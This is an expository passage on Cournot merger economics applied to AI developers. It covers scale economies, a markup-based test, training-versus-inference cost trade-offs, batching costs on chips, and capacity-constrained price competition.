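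Laboratory evidence does not help much in choosing between the equilibria. According to Amir, experiments suggest that people behave roughly as Cournot predicts when the equilibrium is unique and stable. But when Cox and Walker (1998) had people play a two-firm game with one unstable equilibrium and two monopoly equilibria, the players' outputs kept swinging widely and did not settle at any of the three. Amir adds that an unstable equilibrium can still attract players if it is the obvious symmetric choice, and that game theory's standard equilibrium refinements do not rule it out.

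Amir suggests that this version of the model fits what older studies of railroads and trucking called destructive competition. Those industries had strong economies of scale, large capacity and fairly easy entry, and they went through long periods of instability. This is a possible interpretation, but Amir did not estimate the industries' cost curves to test it. In the model, if the second condition fails at every output, an additional competitor makes both buyers and the existing firms worse off, and even an unregulated monopoly is better than any other market outcome.

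### More competitors can reduce welfare even if they lower the price

Economies of scale can change the effect of a merger on total welfare long before they violate the second condition. For values of d between −0.5 and 0, an extra firm always lowers the price in Amir's example. It also divides production into smaller, more expensive operations. With demand P = 100 − Z, total welfare peaks when the number of firms is close to

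n* = −(1 + d)(1 + 2d)/d.

The best number of firms is 97 if d is −0.01 and seven if d is −0.1. If d is −0.3, the formula gives 0.93, so the best whole number is one. Total welfare is then 514 with three firms, 531 with two and 551 with one, even though the price is higher with one firm (78.6) than with two (75).

Amir proves more generally that if average cost falls at some minimum rate, however small, as output grows, total welfare peaks at a finite number of firms. That number may be far larger than in any real market, so the theorem by itself is a weak argument for a merger. He proposes calling an unregulated monopoly natural when one firm maximises total welfare. Under the usual definition, a monopoly is natural if one firm can produce the market's output more cheaply than several, even if it would charge a higher price.

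The HHI does not reflect these cost savings. In the three-to-two merger it rises from 3,333 to 5,000 whatever d is, while total welfare falls at d = 0 and rises in the other two cases. Amir therefore recommends combining the index with a measure of scale economies. An authority concerned only with buyers, however, would judge the merger by whether the price rises or falls, which in this example changes only when d passes −0.5.

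### A test based on the markup

If an authority does not know the slope of demand or of a firm's marginal cost curve in the units that the second condition uses, it can check the condition with percentages instead. The following test is our own calculation, not a published result, and it assumes that firms are in a Cournot equilibrium.

Start from the markup rule, in which b is again the fall in price caused by one more unit:

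P − MC = bx.

The second condition requires an extra unit of output to lower marginal cost by less than b, or −C″ < b. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by MC gives

−C″x/MC < (P − MC)/MC.

The left-hand side is the percentage fall in marginal cost when the firm's output rises by 1%, and the right-hand side is its markup as a fraction of marginal cost. The condition holds at equilibrium if the left-hand side is smaller. For a firm with a 50% markup, marginal cost must therefore fall by less than 0.5% when output rises by 1%. With a 10% markup, the limit is 0.1%. If marginal cost kept falling at the 0.5% rate, doubling output would reduce it by 29%.

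In the three-firm market with d = −0.3, each firm has a marginal cost of 64.7 and a markup of 13.6%, so the limit is 0.136%. Raising output by 1% lowers marginal cost by 0.082%, which is below the limit, so the condition holds. At d = −0.6, the markup is 18.75% and the limit is about 0.19%. The same increase in output lowers marginal cost by 0.225%, which is above the limit, so the condition fails.

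A firm that fails this test responds differently to its rivals, but it can still be choosing its most profitable output. With straight-line demand, profit maximization requires only that marginal cost fall by less than twice the limit. So a firm with a 50% markup whose marginal cost falls by 0.7% for each 1% of extra output may look normal in its own accounts even though it fails the test.

The markup must also come from the behaviour Cournot assumed. If a firm can charge more because its product differs from its rivals' or because it colludes with them, its markup no longer equals bx and the test can give the wrong answer. The test must use marginal cost, not average cost.

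Evidence from French manufacturing suggests that firms can have increasing returns to scale even when their marginal cost rises with output. *Cournot Competition With Heterogenous Firms, Welfare and Misallocation* (De Monte and Koebel, 2025) estimated cost curves from about 1.5 million yearly records of manufacturers between 1994 and 2019. It found increasing returns to scale in about 30% of cases, but marginal cost rose with output in 98%, so most of the scale economies came from fixed costs. The median share of fixed cost in total cost was 28% among firms with at least 500 employees and zero in every smaller size group.

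These estimates assume marginal cost changes linearly with output, so they could miss a steep fall over part of the range. Amir also cites older studies that found falling marginal cost in car making, metals, machinery and electrical equipment. The French figures are a reason not to infer falling marginal cost from scale economies alone, but they cannot establish whether marginal cost falls in a different industry.

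### Passing the test at today's output

The markup test covers only firms' current outputs. But the theorems' second condition, as Georgiadis states it, must hold for every level of a firm's output and of total output.

Amir gives an example with curved demand, P = 1/(Z + 0.9), and a marginal cost of 0.5/(x + 1). With two firms, the markup is 45.6% and a 1% rise in output lowers marginal cost by 0.43%, just under the limit. Adding a third firm raises the price by about 2%, from 0.415 to 0.424, although someone who checked only the two-firm equilibrium would expect the price to fall. The price rises because each firm produces less after entry, and at these lower outputs the fall in marginal cost is above the limit. With three firms, the markup is only 26%, and a 1% rise in output lowers marginal cost by 0.33%.

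A firm that grows after a merger can cross the line in the other direction. Suppose again that three equal firms face P = 100 − Z and a marginal cost of 70, but that marginal cost now falls by 1.2 with each unit a firm makes beyond its eighth. Each firm sells 7.5 units at a price of 77.5. Marginal cost is flat at that output, so all three firms pass the test easily.

If two of them merge and produce everything in one place, the merged firm operates on the falling part of the marginal cost curve. It expands their joint output from 15 units to 18, while the third firm cuts back from 7.5 to 6. The price falls to 76, and this time the equilibrium is stable. Either partner could have reached the cheaper range alone, so the saving is not a synergy. But neither had ever made more than eight units, so an authority would find no evidence of the fall in marginal cost in their past production records.

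## Does the cost of training lower marginal cost, or is it only a fixed cost?

Once a developer has trained a model, the training cost is fixed and does not affect marginal cost. Before training, however, the developer chooses how much to spend. If it expects heavy use, it can pay for extra training that makes each answer cheaper to produce, so the more output it plans for, the lower its marginal cost. It can also spend more to make the model better, which affects how many developers the market can support.

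### What developers spend

R&D compute is the computing capacity a developer uses to run experiments, generate training data and train models, including models it never releases. Developers whose spending figures are public generally spend more on R&D compute than on inference.

| Spending in $ billions | R&D compute | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 5 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 9 | over 8 |
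| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of 8.9 | under 3 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 0.142 | 0.038 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.183 | 0.009 |

The research group Epoch AI took its 2024 figures for OpenAI from press reports, and the 2025 R&D figure is a projection. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also puts OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly even. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports from audited accounts that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for R&D that year and $6.0 billion for the cost of revenue. Zitron believes the R&D payment was mostly for training. If so, R&D's share would be larger than Epoch AI estimates, although OpenAI also rents capacity from other companies.

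Epoch AI again relied on press reports for Anthropic in 2025 and calls its estimates somewhat speculative. The 2026 figures come from the company's prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total, and Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives the split. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public in January 2026.

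These amounts are growing quickly. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra. OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to a presentation it prepared in July (reported in Stan 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Both totals include inference.

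Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training run, which produces the model customers use, accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Two merging developers might therefore save more by avoiding duplicate experiments than by training one final model instead of two.

### When the model already exists

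Let F be the cost of training, expressed as a daily amount over the time the model is in use. As a fixed cost, F does not affect how much the developer chooses to sell. Neither of Farrell and Shapiro's conditions contains F, so the size of F does not affect whether they hold.

The fixed cost of training, F, affects how many developers can stay in business. With demand P = 14 − Q and a marginal cost of $2, each of n identical developers earns [12/(n + 1)]² million dollars a day before training costs. That is $16 million with two developers, $9 million with three and $5.8 million with four. If training costs each developer $8 million a day, three can cover it but four can't. If it costs $10 million, only two can.

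A developer that can't cover F may keep selling its current model, which still earns money as long as the price is above marginal cost, and decide not to train another. That decision can come up quickly. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, from August to December 2025. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI earned about $2 billion in those months after paying for inference, but had spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before the launch.

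Saving fixed costs can also make a merger profitable. When two of three identical developers merged in the earlier example, their combined profit fell by $2 million a day and the price rose from $5 to $6. If training a model costs $8 million a day and the merged firm trains one instead of two, the merger raises their combined profit by $6 million a day. The price still rises to $6 and buyers still lose $8.5 million a day, but total welfare rises by $4.5 million a day instead of falling by $3.5 million.

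At that training cost, a new developer could enter after the merger, earn $1 million a day and bring the price back to $5. If training cost $10 million, the original three developers would each have been losing $1 million a day. One of them would probably have stopped training new models eventually, so the price would have risen even without a merger.

### Paying more for training to make answers cheaper

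A model's size is the number of its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A larger model needs more computation to produce each token. A smaller model can often perform as well as a larger one if the developer trains it on more data, so a developer can spend more on training to reduce the cost of inference.

Suppose a developer that spends T on training has a unit cost of inference of

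kT^(−α).

Here k is a constant, and α is the percentage fall in unit cost when training spending rises by 1%. For a planned output of q, the total cost is

T + kqT^(−α).

The developer should increase T until another dollar of training saves exactly one dollar of inference. This happens when αkqT^(−α−1) = 1, or

T = (αkq)^(1/(1+α)).

At this level, training costs α times as much as inference. Substituting T back into the total gives

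C(q) = [(1 + α)/α] × (αkq)^(1/(1+α)).

The total is proportional to q^(1/(1+α)), so it grows more slowly than output. Long-run marginal cost, the increase in this total when planned output rises by one unit, is proportional to q^(−α/(1+α)). It therefore falls by α/(1+α) percent when planned output rises by 1%.

Let α be 0.5 and k be 4, with costs in millions of dollars a day and output in trillions of tokens a day. A developer that plans to sell 4 trillion tokens a day spends $4 million a day on training and $2 to serve each million tokens. If it plans to sell 8 trillion, it spends $6.35 million on training, and its marginal cost of serving a million tokens falls by about 21%, to $1.59. But if it trains for 4 trillion and unexpectedly sells 8 trillion, its marginal cost stays at $2.

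With α = 0.5, long-run marginal cost falls by one third of a percent for each 1% increase in output. By the markup test above, the second condition holds if the developer's markup is more than 33% of marginal cost. A developer that covers the cost of its training always meets this condition, because its average cost is (1 + α) times its marginal cost and it therefore needs a markup of at least 50% to break even. A developer that relies on investors to pay for training could have a markup too small to meet it.

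The theorems also require the condition to hold at outputs other than today's. With demand P = 14 − Q and the costs in this example, the condition fails for any developer that sells less than about 1.04 trillion tokens a day, because marginal cost falls steeply at low output. But the formula may not be realistic in that range, since even a little-used model needs a certain amount of training to be useful.

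Suppose three identical developers with these costs each sell 2.95 trillion tokens a day at a marginal cost of $2.21, and the price is $5.16. If two of them merge and both remaining firms keep using their existing models, the price rises by 19%, to $6.14. A simulation with constant marginal cost would predict the same increase. But when the two firms train their next models, they plan for larger sales, so they spend more on training and reduce their marginal cost to $2. The price then falls to $6, which is still 16% higher than before the merger.

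The merger is also profitable in the long run. After paying for training, the merging firms earned a combined $10.8 million a day before the merger, and the merged firm earns $12 million. A simulation that assumes constant marginal cost can therefore be right about the first few months but slightly overstate the eventual price rise and wrongly predict that merging would reduce the firms' profits.

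### How much does extra training save?

Research on this trade-off builds on Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022. DeepMind estimated the model size and amount of training data that give the best performance for a fixed training budget. It arrived at about 20 training tokens per parameter, though *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that later work on the same data put the figure closer to 25.

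The Chinchilla rule ignores the cost of using the model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana et al., 2024) adds that cost and finds that developers expecting heavy use should train smaller models for longer. In its experiments with small models, quality kept improving as the number of training tokens per parameter rose, and it calls for further work on ratios above 10,000. Developers already train well past the Chinchilla ratio. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) gives the examples of Llama-7B, trained on 1 trillion tokens (about 140 per parameter), and Gemma-2-9B, trained on 8 trillion (about 890 per parameter).

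None of these papers estimates α, but the general form of the Chinchilla law makes a rough calculation possible. The law expresses a model's error as a constant plus two terms, one that shrinks as the model gets larger and another that shrinks as the training data grows. Suppose that both terms shrink with the power 0.35, close to published estimates, and that they are equal at the Chinchilla ratio. If m is the size of the model and t the amount of data, both relative to the Chinchilla choice, performance stays the same when

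m^(−0.35) + t^(−0.35) = 2.

The cost of training is roughly proportional to m × t, and the cost of serving a token to m.

| Model size and cost per token | Training data | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1/4 | 16.4 | 4.1 |

The first halving of inference cost adds only 25% to the training bill, but the second more than triples the bill. A model below about 14% of the original's size cannot match the original's performance, however much data it is trained on.

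So α is large for a developer close to the Chinchilla ratio and becomes smaller as the developer trains for longer. This limits the fall in long-run marginal cost to about 0.25% for each 1% increase in planned output, if the developer always chooses the cheapest combination of size and data. The fall is 0.24% at Llama-7B's ratio and 0.17% at Gemma-2-9B's. The maximum becomes 0.28% if the power is 0.28, and 0.23% if it is 0.40. On these figures, a markup of 30% would be enough to satisfy the second condition.

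This calculation leaves out improvements in model design, which can also make inference cheaper and would make α larger. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* adds model design to the scaling law, after training more than 60 models with up to 339 million parameters. However, customers want answers rather than tokens, and in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, the cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model produces. A smaller model that needs twice as many tokens to solve a problem could therefore lose its whole cost advantage. There is no reliable estimate of either effect for frontier models.

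Available estimates of markups are above 30%, some of them far above. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's gross margin during GPT-5's tenure at about 30% of revenue, which is a markup of 43% over the cost of inference, including inference for free ChatGPT users. Anthropic projected a gross margin of around 40% for 2025, a markup of 67%. R&D World reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2026 that Anthropic's margin on inference had risen above 70%, which would mean a markup of more than 230%.

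These markups are over average inference cost, but the test requires markups over marginal cost. They are also weak evidence of whether developers compete as Cournot assumed. With those reservations, the tradeoff between model size and training length does not seem steep enough to violate the second condition. The cost of inference per request may still rise or fall as a developer serves more requests with the same model.

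The spending figures also suggest that R&D compute is not mainly used to make answers cheaper. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs, less than a third of what it spent on inference, but its total R&D compute cost nearly three times as much as inference. Much of the remaining R&D compute presumably went into finding ways to build more capable models.

### Paying more for training to build a better model

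In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. Training is expensive and running a trained model is cheap, so average cost falls as use grows. One company can also make several models for different uses more cheaply than separate companies could. Chips, data and skilled staff are scarce as well. Vipra and Korinek expect one or a few leading producers, with intense competition among developers behind the frontier. They want authorities to keep the market open to new entrants and suggest that the leading producers may need to be regulated like public utilities.

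Vipra and Korinek's argument about scale concerns average cost, so it is compatible with flat marginal cost and therefore with the second condition. But falling average cost does not by itself explain why the market would stay concentrated as it grows. They think AI's potential market may be the whole economy, and a market that large could support many developers if the cost of training stayed the same.

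John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) offers an explanation. Sutton distinguished costs set by technology, such as the price of a factory of efficient size, from "endogenous sunk costs", which firms choose to incur to attract buyers, such as advertising and R&D. When a market grows, firms have more to gain from attracting buyers, so they spend more. This makes entry more expensive, and the market may stay concentrated however large it becomes. Sutton compared food and drink industries in six countries and found this pattern in industries that advertised heavily. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, larger markets could be much less concentrated.

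A version of his theory uses Cournot competition. Suppose buyers spend a total of S and want the most quality for their money. If n developers are equally good, each has a market share of 1/n. The elasticity of demand is 1 here, so by the markup rule each developer keeps 1/n of its revenue after paying for inference, or S/n² in total. If training has a fixed price F, developers enter until S/n² = F, which gives

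n = √(S/F).

A market four times as large then has twice as many developers.

Now suppose developers choose the quality of their models, and raising it by 1% requires β% more spending on training. By making its model 1% better than the others, a developer gains about ((n − 1)/n)² percentage points of market share. This adds 2(n − 1)²/n³ percent of S to its profit before training costs, while the improvement costs it an extra β percent of F. It stops improving the model when the two amounts are equal:

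2S(n − 1)²/n³ = βF.

With free entry, F is again equal to S/n². Substituting this leaves

2(n − 1)²/n = β.

S no longer appears, so the number of developers does not depend on market size. There is room for about three developers if β is 2.7, four if it is 4.5, and five if it is 6.4. When the market doubles, each developer spends twice as much on training and no new developers enter.

AI developers' spending has risen, as Sutton's theory predicts. According to Zitron's figures, OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, while its R&D spending rose from $7.8 billion to $19.2 billion. The number of leading developers has stayed small but has not shrunk to one. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek discussed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the main frontier producers, and Epoch AI also includes Meta and SpaceXAI among the top developers it tracked at the end of 2025.

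Two or three years of rapid growth are weak evidence for a theory about where markets end up. In the version with three developers, each spends a third of its revenue on training. OpenAI spent almost one and a half times its revenue on R&D in 2025. Investors covered the difference, hoping for much larger sales later. If those sales don't arrive, some of today's developers may not survive. There is also no good estimate of β for AI models.

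In this version of the theory, a merger can reduce model quality, which a simulation of prices alone would miss. If two of the three developers merge and nobody replaces them, each remaining developer cuts its training spending from 11.1% of S to 9.4%. With β at 2.7, this makes its model about 6% worse. The price per token also rises by a third, so buyers get about 30% less quality per dollar.

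## Does serving one more request get cheaper as a developer grows?

Once a model is trained, the second condition depends on the cost of answering one more request. A chip can often answer hundreds of requests together for about the cost of answering one, so the cost per request falls steeply as an idle chip fills up. But a developer that already keeps many chips full has to add chips in proportion to its traffic, so each further request costs about the same as the last.

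### How requests share a chip

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and does about two arithmetic operations with each one. Reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. If several requests are waiting, the chip can read the parameters once and use them for all the requests, which engineers call batching.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip. Let N be the number of parameters, p the bytes of memory each one takes up, B the bytes the chip can read per second, C the operations it can do per second, and b the number of requests in the batch. The chip time needed per token is the larger of

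pN/(bB) and 2N/C.

The first term is the reading time, which the requests share, and the second is the arithmetic, which they don't. The two are equal when

b* = pC/(2B).

Each second, Nvidia's H100 chip can do 10¹⁵ operations and read 3.3 trillion bytes. With two bytes per parameter, b* is about 303. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using Erdil's assumption that each chip rents for $2 an hour. Costs are per million tokens, and speeds are in tokens per second per user.

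| Requests at once | Cost, short text | Speed, short text | Cost, 10,000 tokens of text | Speed, 10,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.69 | 206 | $2.91 | 191 |
| 10 | $0.27 | 206 | $0.49 | 113 |
| 48 | $0.056 | 206 | $0.28 | 42 |
| 303 | $0.009 | 206 | does not fit | |
| 606 | $0.009 | 103 | does not fit | |

With short texts, the cost falls by a factor of 303 and then stops falling. A larger batch only slows down everyone's answer.

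Long texts change this because the chip also stores intermediate results for each request's text and rereads them for every new token. Requests can't share these results. The results for a 10,000-token text take up about 1.3 gigabytes, so only 48 such requests fit alongside the model in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. At 48 requests, the cost has fallen about tenfold, and even unlimited memory couldn't bring it below $0.22.

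These are best-case figures. Erdil assumes that in practice chips reach only 70% to 75% of their rated speeds. Larger models also run on several chips, which exchange more data as the batch grows. A provider that wants fast answers may therefore choose a smaller batch than b*. When Erdil allows for customers' willingness to pay for speed, the best batch sizes for five larger models range from 58 to 247 requests, on 7 to 100 chips.

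Measurements show the same pattern with smaller savings. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) measured costs on two types of Nvidia chip and found that they fell most steeply at very light loads. It also cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. If the requests had shared all the work, the factor would have been six.

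### From one chip to thousands

The table shows average cost. The developer pays the same rent for a chip whether its batch of requests is full or nearly empty, so an extra request costs almost nothing until the batch is full. The developer then has to rent another set of chips and load another copy of the model. Total cost therefore rises in equal steps, and a developer with many copies pays about the same for each additional thousand requests.

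The remaining gain from growth comes from filling the last copy of the model more fully. A developer with n full copies and one nearly empty copy pays at most 1/n more per token than the minimum. That is at most 100% more with one full copy, 10% more with ten and 0.3% more with 300.

Leading developers appear to be far along this curve. In Erdil's calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, 54 chips serve 247 requests at 116 tokens per second each, or about 2.5 billion tokens a day. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Customers who pay by usage contributed 79% of revenue in the first nine months, and the highest list price was $50 per million output tokens. If only a quarter of usage revenue came from output tokens, all sold at that price, Anthropic would have produced about 0.7 trillion of them a day. Serving that many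 would take roughly 290 copies of DeepSeek-V3. Renting the chips for each copy would cost about $2,600 a day, a very small step for a company with sales of $184 million a day.

Frontier models may need larger batches than this. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic. But different requests use different parameters, so the chips must still read nearly all the parameters to serve a large batch. For a model that uses a tenth of its parameters per token, b* rises to about 3,000. At 100 tokens per second per request, Anthropic's 0.7 trillion tokens a day would mean about 84,000 requests in progress at once, or 28 batches of that size.

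Anthropic divides this traffic among several models and data centers, so a little-used model may still run in batches that are too small. A new developer with 1% of the traffic would have only 840 requests in progress and could save a lot by growing. Growth therefore lowers costs more for a new developer than a merger does for two leading ones.

A larger developer also needs proportionally less spare capacity for random bursts of traffic. If requests arrive independently, this spare capacity grows with the square root of traffic. With 84,000 requests in progress, a margin of three standard deviations is about 870 requests, or 1%. Doubling the traffic reduces the margin to 0.7%. Daily peaks are a bigger problem, but two developers whose customers work the same hours can't reduce them by merging. Anthropic offers discounts for work that can wait, which probably helps it use chips at quieter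 times.

Compute contracts make an extra request even cheaper while the contracted chips have spare capacity. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts listed in the company's October prospectus is non-cancellable. Using an idle reserved chip adds little cost beyond electricity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion and its operating cost at $0.9 billion a year. Spread over five years, the up-front cost is $7.6 billion a year, so operating costs are only about 11% of the total annual cost, and some of those don't depend on the number of requests either.

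Marginal cost is therefore roughly flat both when the developer is filling idle chips and when it is planning how many to rent, though it is much lower with idle chips. It can rise sharply when all the chips are in use and more are hard to get.

### Prices that fall over time

The price of AI has dropped quickly, which can look like evidence of falling marginal cost. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That is a faster decline than for any other transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Estimates vary widely with the method and the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

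But the second condition compares different outputs at the same time, with the same technology. Suppose a developer serves 4 trillion tokens a day at a marginal cost of $2 per million. A year later it has better chips and a smaller model, and serves 8 trillion at $1. If it could also serve 4 trillion at $1 with the new chips and model, the cost curve has shifted down, but marginal cost doesn't fall with output. An authority that compared only the two years would wrongly conclude that doubling output halves marginal cost.

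Much of the improvement is available to developers of any size. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much work as before. A small developer that buys the newer chips gets this gain too.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. The price of an unchanged model fell by about 10% a year, while the price adjusted for quality fell by about 52%, mostly because new models offered better quality for the price. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models used more tokens.

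Prices fell only slightly for unchanged models, which is consistent with a flat marginal cost. This is weak evidence, because a provider can keep its price the same while its costs fall. If the authority could see providers' costs, it would learn more by comparing large and small providers that run the same open model on the same date.

### What does an 85% margin measure?

Anthropic reports a ratio it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by spending on compute and infrastructure. According to Tully, it rose from about 0.7 at the end of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It then fell to 1.72 in the third quarter. Sacra reports that the decline was mainly due to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. Compute costs therefore left 52% of revenue in the second quarter and 42% in the third, but these costs include research and training, so the percentages are not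 margins on inference.

Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, reports a much higher figure, 85%, from the prospectus. This is probably the share of revenue left after paying for inference, the running of models for customers, but before any research or training. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and Downing's breakdown of the filing puts inference at under $3 billion, which leaves more than 81%. An 85% margin would mean spending about $2.4 billion on inference, which fits that breakdown. The figure can't be a margin over all compute, because compute and infrastructure took 55% of revenue in that half.

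Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. That estimate and the 85% figure probably include different costs in the cost of sales. Margins are also hard to compare between companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI account differently for some sales through cloud partners (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of a developer's tokens and keeps $20, and the tokens cost $30 to serve. If the developer counts the full $100 as revenue and treats the $20 as a selling expense, its inference margin is 70%. If it counts only the $80 it receives, the margin is 62.5%.

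Even a perfectly measured accounting margin is an average, so the same accounts could be consistent with very different markups over marginal cost. An 85% margin means that $100 of sales comes with $15 of inference cost, a markup of 567% over average cost. If the developer has idle chips and another $100 of sales adds only $1.50 in costs, its markup over marginal cost is more than 6,000%. If its chips are fully used and extra capacity costs three times as much as capacity under its existing contracts, the same sales add $45 in costs, and the markup is 122%.

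### When would the second condition fail?

If marginal cost is flat, any positive markup passes the markup test. Inference at a leading developer with spare capacity therefore very likely satisfies the second condition, whether or not the 85% figure is right.

In the experiment by Zhuang and colleagues, the average cost per token fell by about 0.53% for each 1% increase in simultaneous requests. That saving came from filling existing hardware, so a developer with hundreds of copies already running at capacity can't repeat it by adding more copies. At OpenAI's 43% markup, the lowest of the estimates above, the test allows a fall of less than 0.43%, so someone who confused average cost with marginal cost could wrongly conclude that the test isn't met.

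The condition would fail only if something else made each additional copy cheaper to run, such as engineering work that recovers its cost only at large scale. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Erdil calculates that this roughly doubles the speed at which a provider can serve Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta, at a similar cost per token. A developer that expects more traffic has more reason to pay for such work, but the largest developers have probably already adopted the methods that save the most.

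Volume discounts on chips could also lower marginal cost. If the price per chip fell by 10% each time a developer doubled its order, and chips were its only cost, marginal cost would fall by about 0.15% for each 1% increase in output. The condition would then fail only at markups below 15%. If a price war cut markups to 10%, a discount of 7% per doubling would be enough to make the condition fail. But such low markups in a market with only a few developers would suggest they were competing on price, and the markup test assumes they choose quantities.

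## Do AI developers compete on quantity or on price?

AI developers publish price lists. According to Sacra, Anthropic charged $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1 in late 2026. Customers see these prices and decide how much to buy. In Cournot's model, by contrast, firms first choose quantities, and the price then adjusts until everything sells.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand raised this objection in 1883. Suppose developers A and B set prices, and each could serve the whole market at $2 per million tokens. If A charges $6, B can charge $5.99 and take every customer, and they will keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $2. With three such developers, a merger of two would leave the price at $2, because the two remaining firms would still undercut each other. Cournot's model predicts that the merger would raise the price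 from $5 to $6.

### How limited capacity can lead to the Cournot price

The best-known defence of the quantity model is *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983). In its model, two firms build capacity, learn how much the other has built, and then set prices. Neither can sell more than its capacity.

Let demand be P = 14 − Q again, and suppose the $2 is the cost of renting capacity for a million tokens. Once a developer has the capacity, serving a token costs nothing. Solving the model starts with the second stage.

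Suppose A and B each have capacity for 4 trillion tokens a day. If both charge $6, they sell everything they can produce. A gains nothing by charging less, since it has no more to sell. If A charges $7, B still sells its 4 trillion and A gets the remaining demand, which is 14 − 7 − 4, or 3 trillion. A's revenue falls from $24 million a day to $21 million, so both stay at $6.

Now suppose A has a capacity of 6 and B has 4. They could sell all 10 at $4, but A earns $25 million instead of $24 million if it charges $5, lets B sell out, and sells 5 to the remaining customers. B can then charge almost $5 too, which gives A a reason to undercut it, so no pair of fixed prices is stable. In equilibrium, both firms vary their prices unpredictably between about $4.17 and $5, and A earns $25 million on average. It could have earned the same with a capacity of 5, so the sixth trillion cost it $2 million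 a day and added no revenue. Prices fall to zero only if each firm has enough capacity to serve everyone who would take the product for free.

In the first stage, then, if B has 4, A can expect these daily profits:

| A's capacity | Revenue | Cost of capacity | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 25 | 12 | 13 |

Up to a capacity of 5, these are the profits A would earn in Cournot's model. A and B each do best by choosing a capacity of 4, and the price is $6. Kreps and Scheinkman prove that this is the only possible outcome.

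The result holds even if capacity is not the main cost. If serving customers also costs money, the firms reach the Cournot outcome for the two costs combined, as long as an extra unit of capacity costs something. But the proof assumes that the marginal cost of capacity never falls. Volume discounts on chips would violate this assumption, even if they were small enough to satisfy Farrell and Shapiro's second condition. The proof also assumes that the firms know what demand will be. Kreps and Scheinkman left open whether uncertain demand would change the result dramatically, as colleagues had suggested to them.

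Kreps and Scheinkman did not offer their two-stage model as a description of any important industry. They thought real competition had more than two stages, and that whether Cournot or Bertrand fits depends on the details of each market.

### Who gets served when the cheap seller runs out?

The example assumed that when A raised its price to $7, B's 4 trillion tokens went to the customers who valued them most. Kreps and Scheinkman warn that this assumption is "not innocuous". *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model* (Davidson and Deneckere, 1986) shows how much their result depends on it.

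Suppose instead that B serves customers in random order. At $6 there is demand for 8 trillion tokens, and B can meet half of it. B therefore also leaves unserved half of the 7 trillion tokens of demand from customers who would pay $7 or more. If A raises its price to $7, it sells 3.5 trillion tokens and earns $24.5 million, compared with $24 million at $6. The Cournot price is no longer stable, even though both firms have the Cournot capacity.

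Davidson and Deneckere conclude that the Cournot outcome is unlikely in such markets. Competition tends to be tougher than in Cournot's model, and the firms tend to differ in size and charge different prices. Moreno and Ubeda (2006) later proposed another model of price competition in which firms that settle on definite prices use all their capacity and produce the Cournot quantities, so the defence still holds in some versions of the model.

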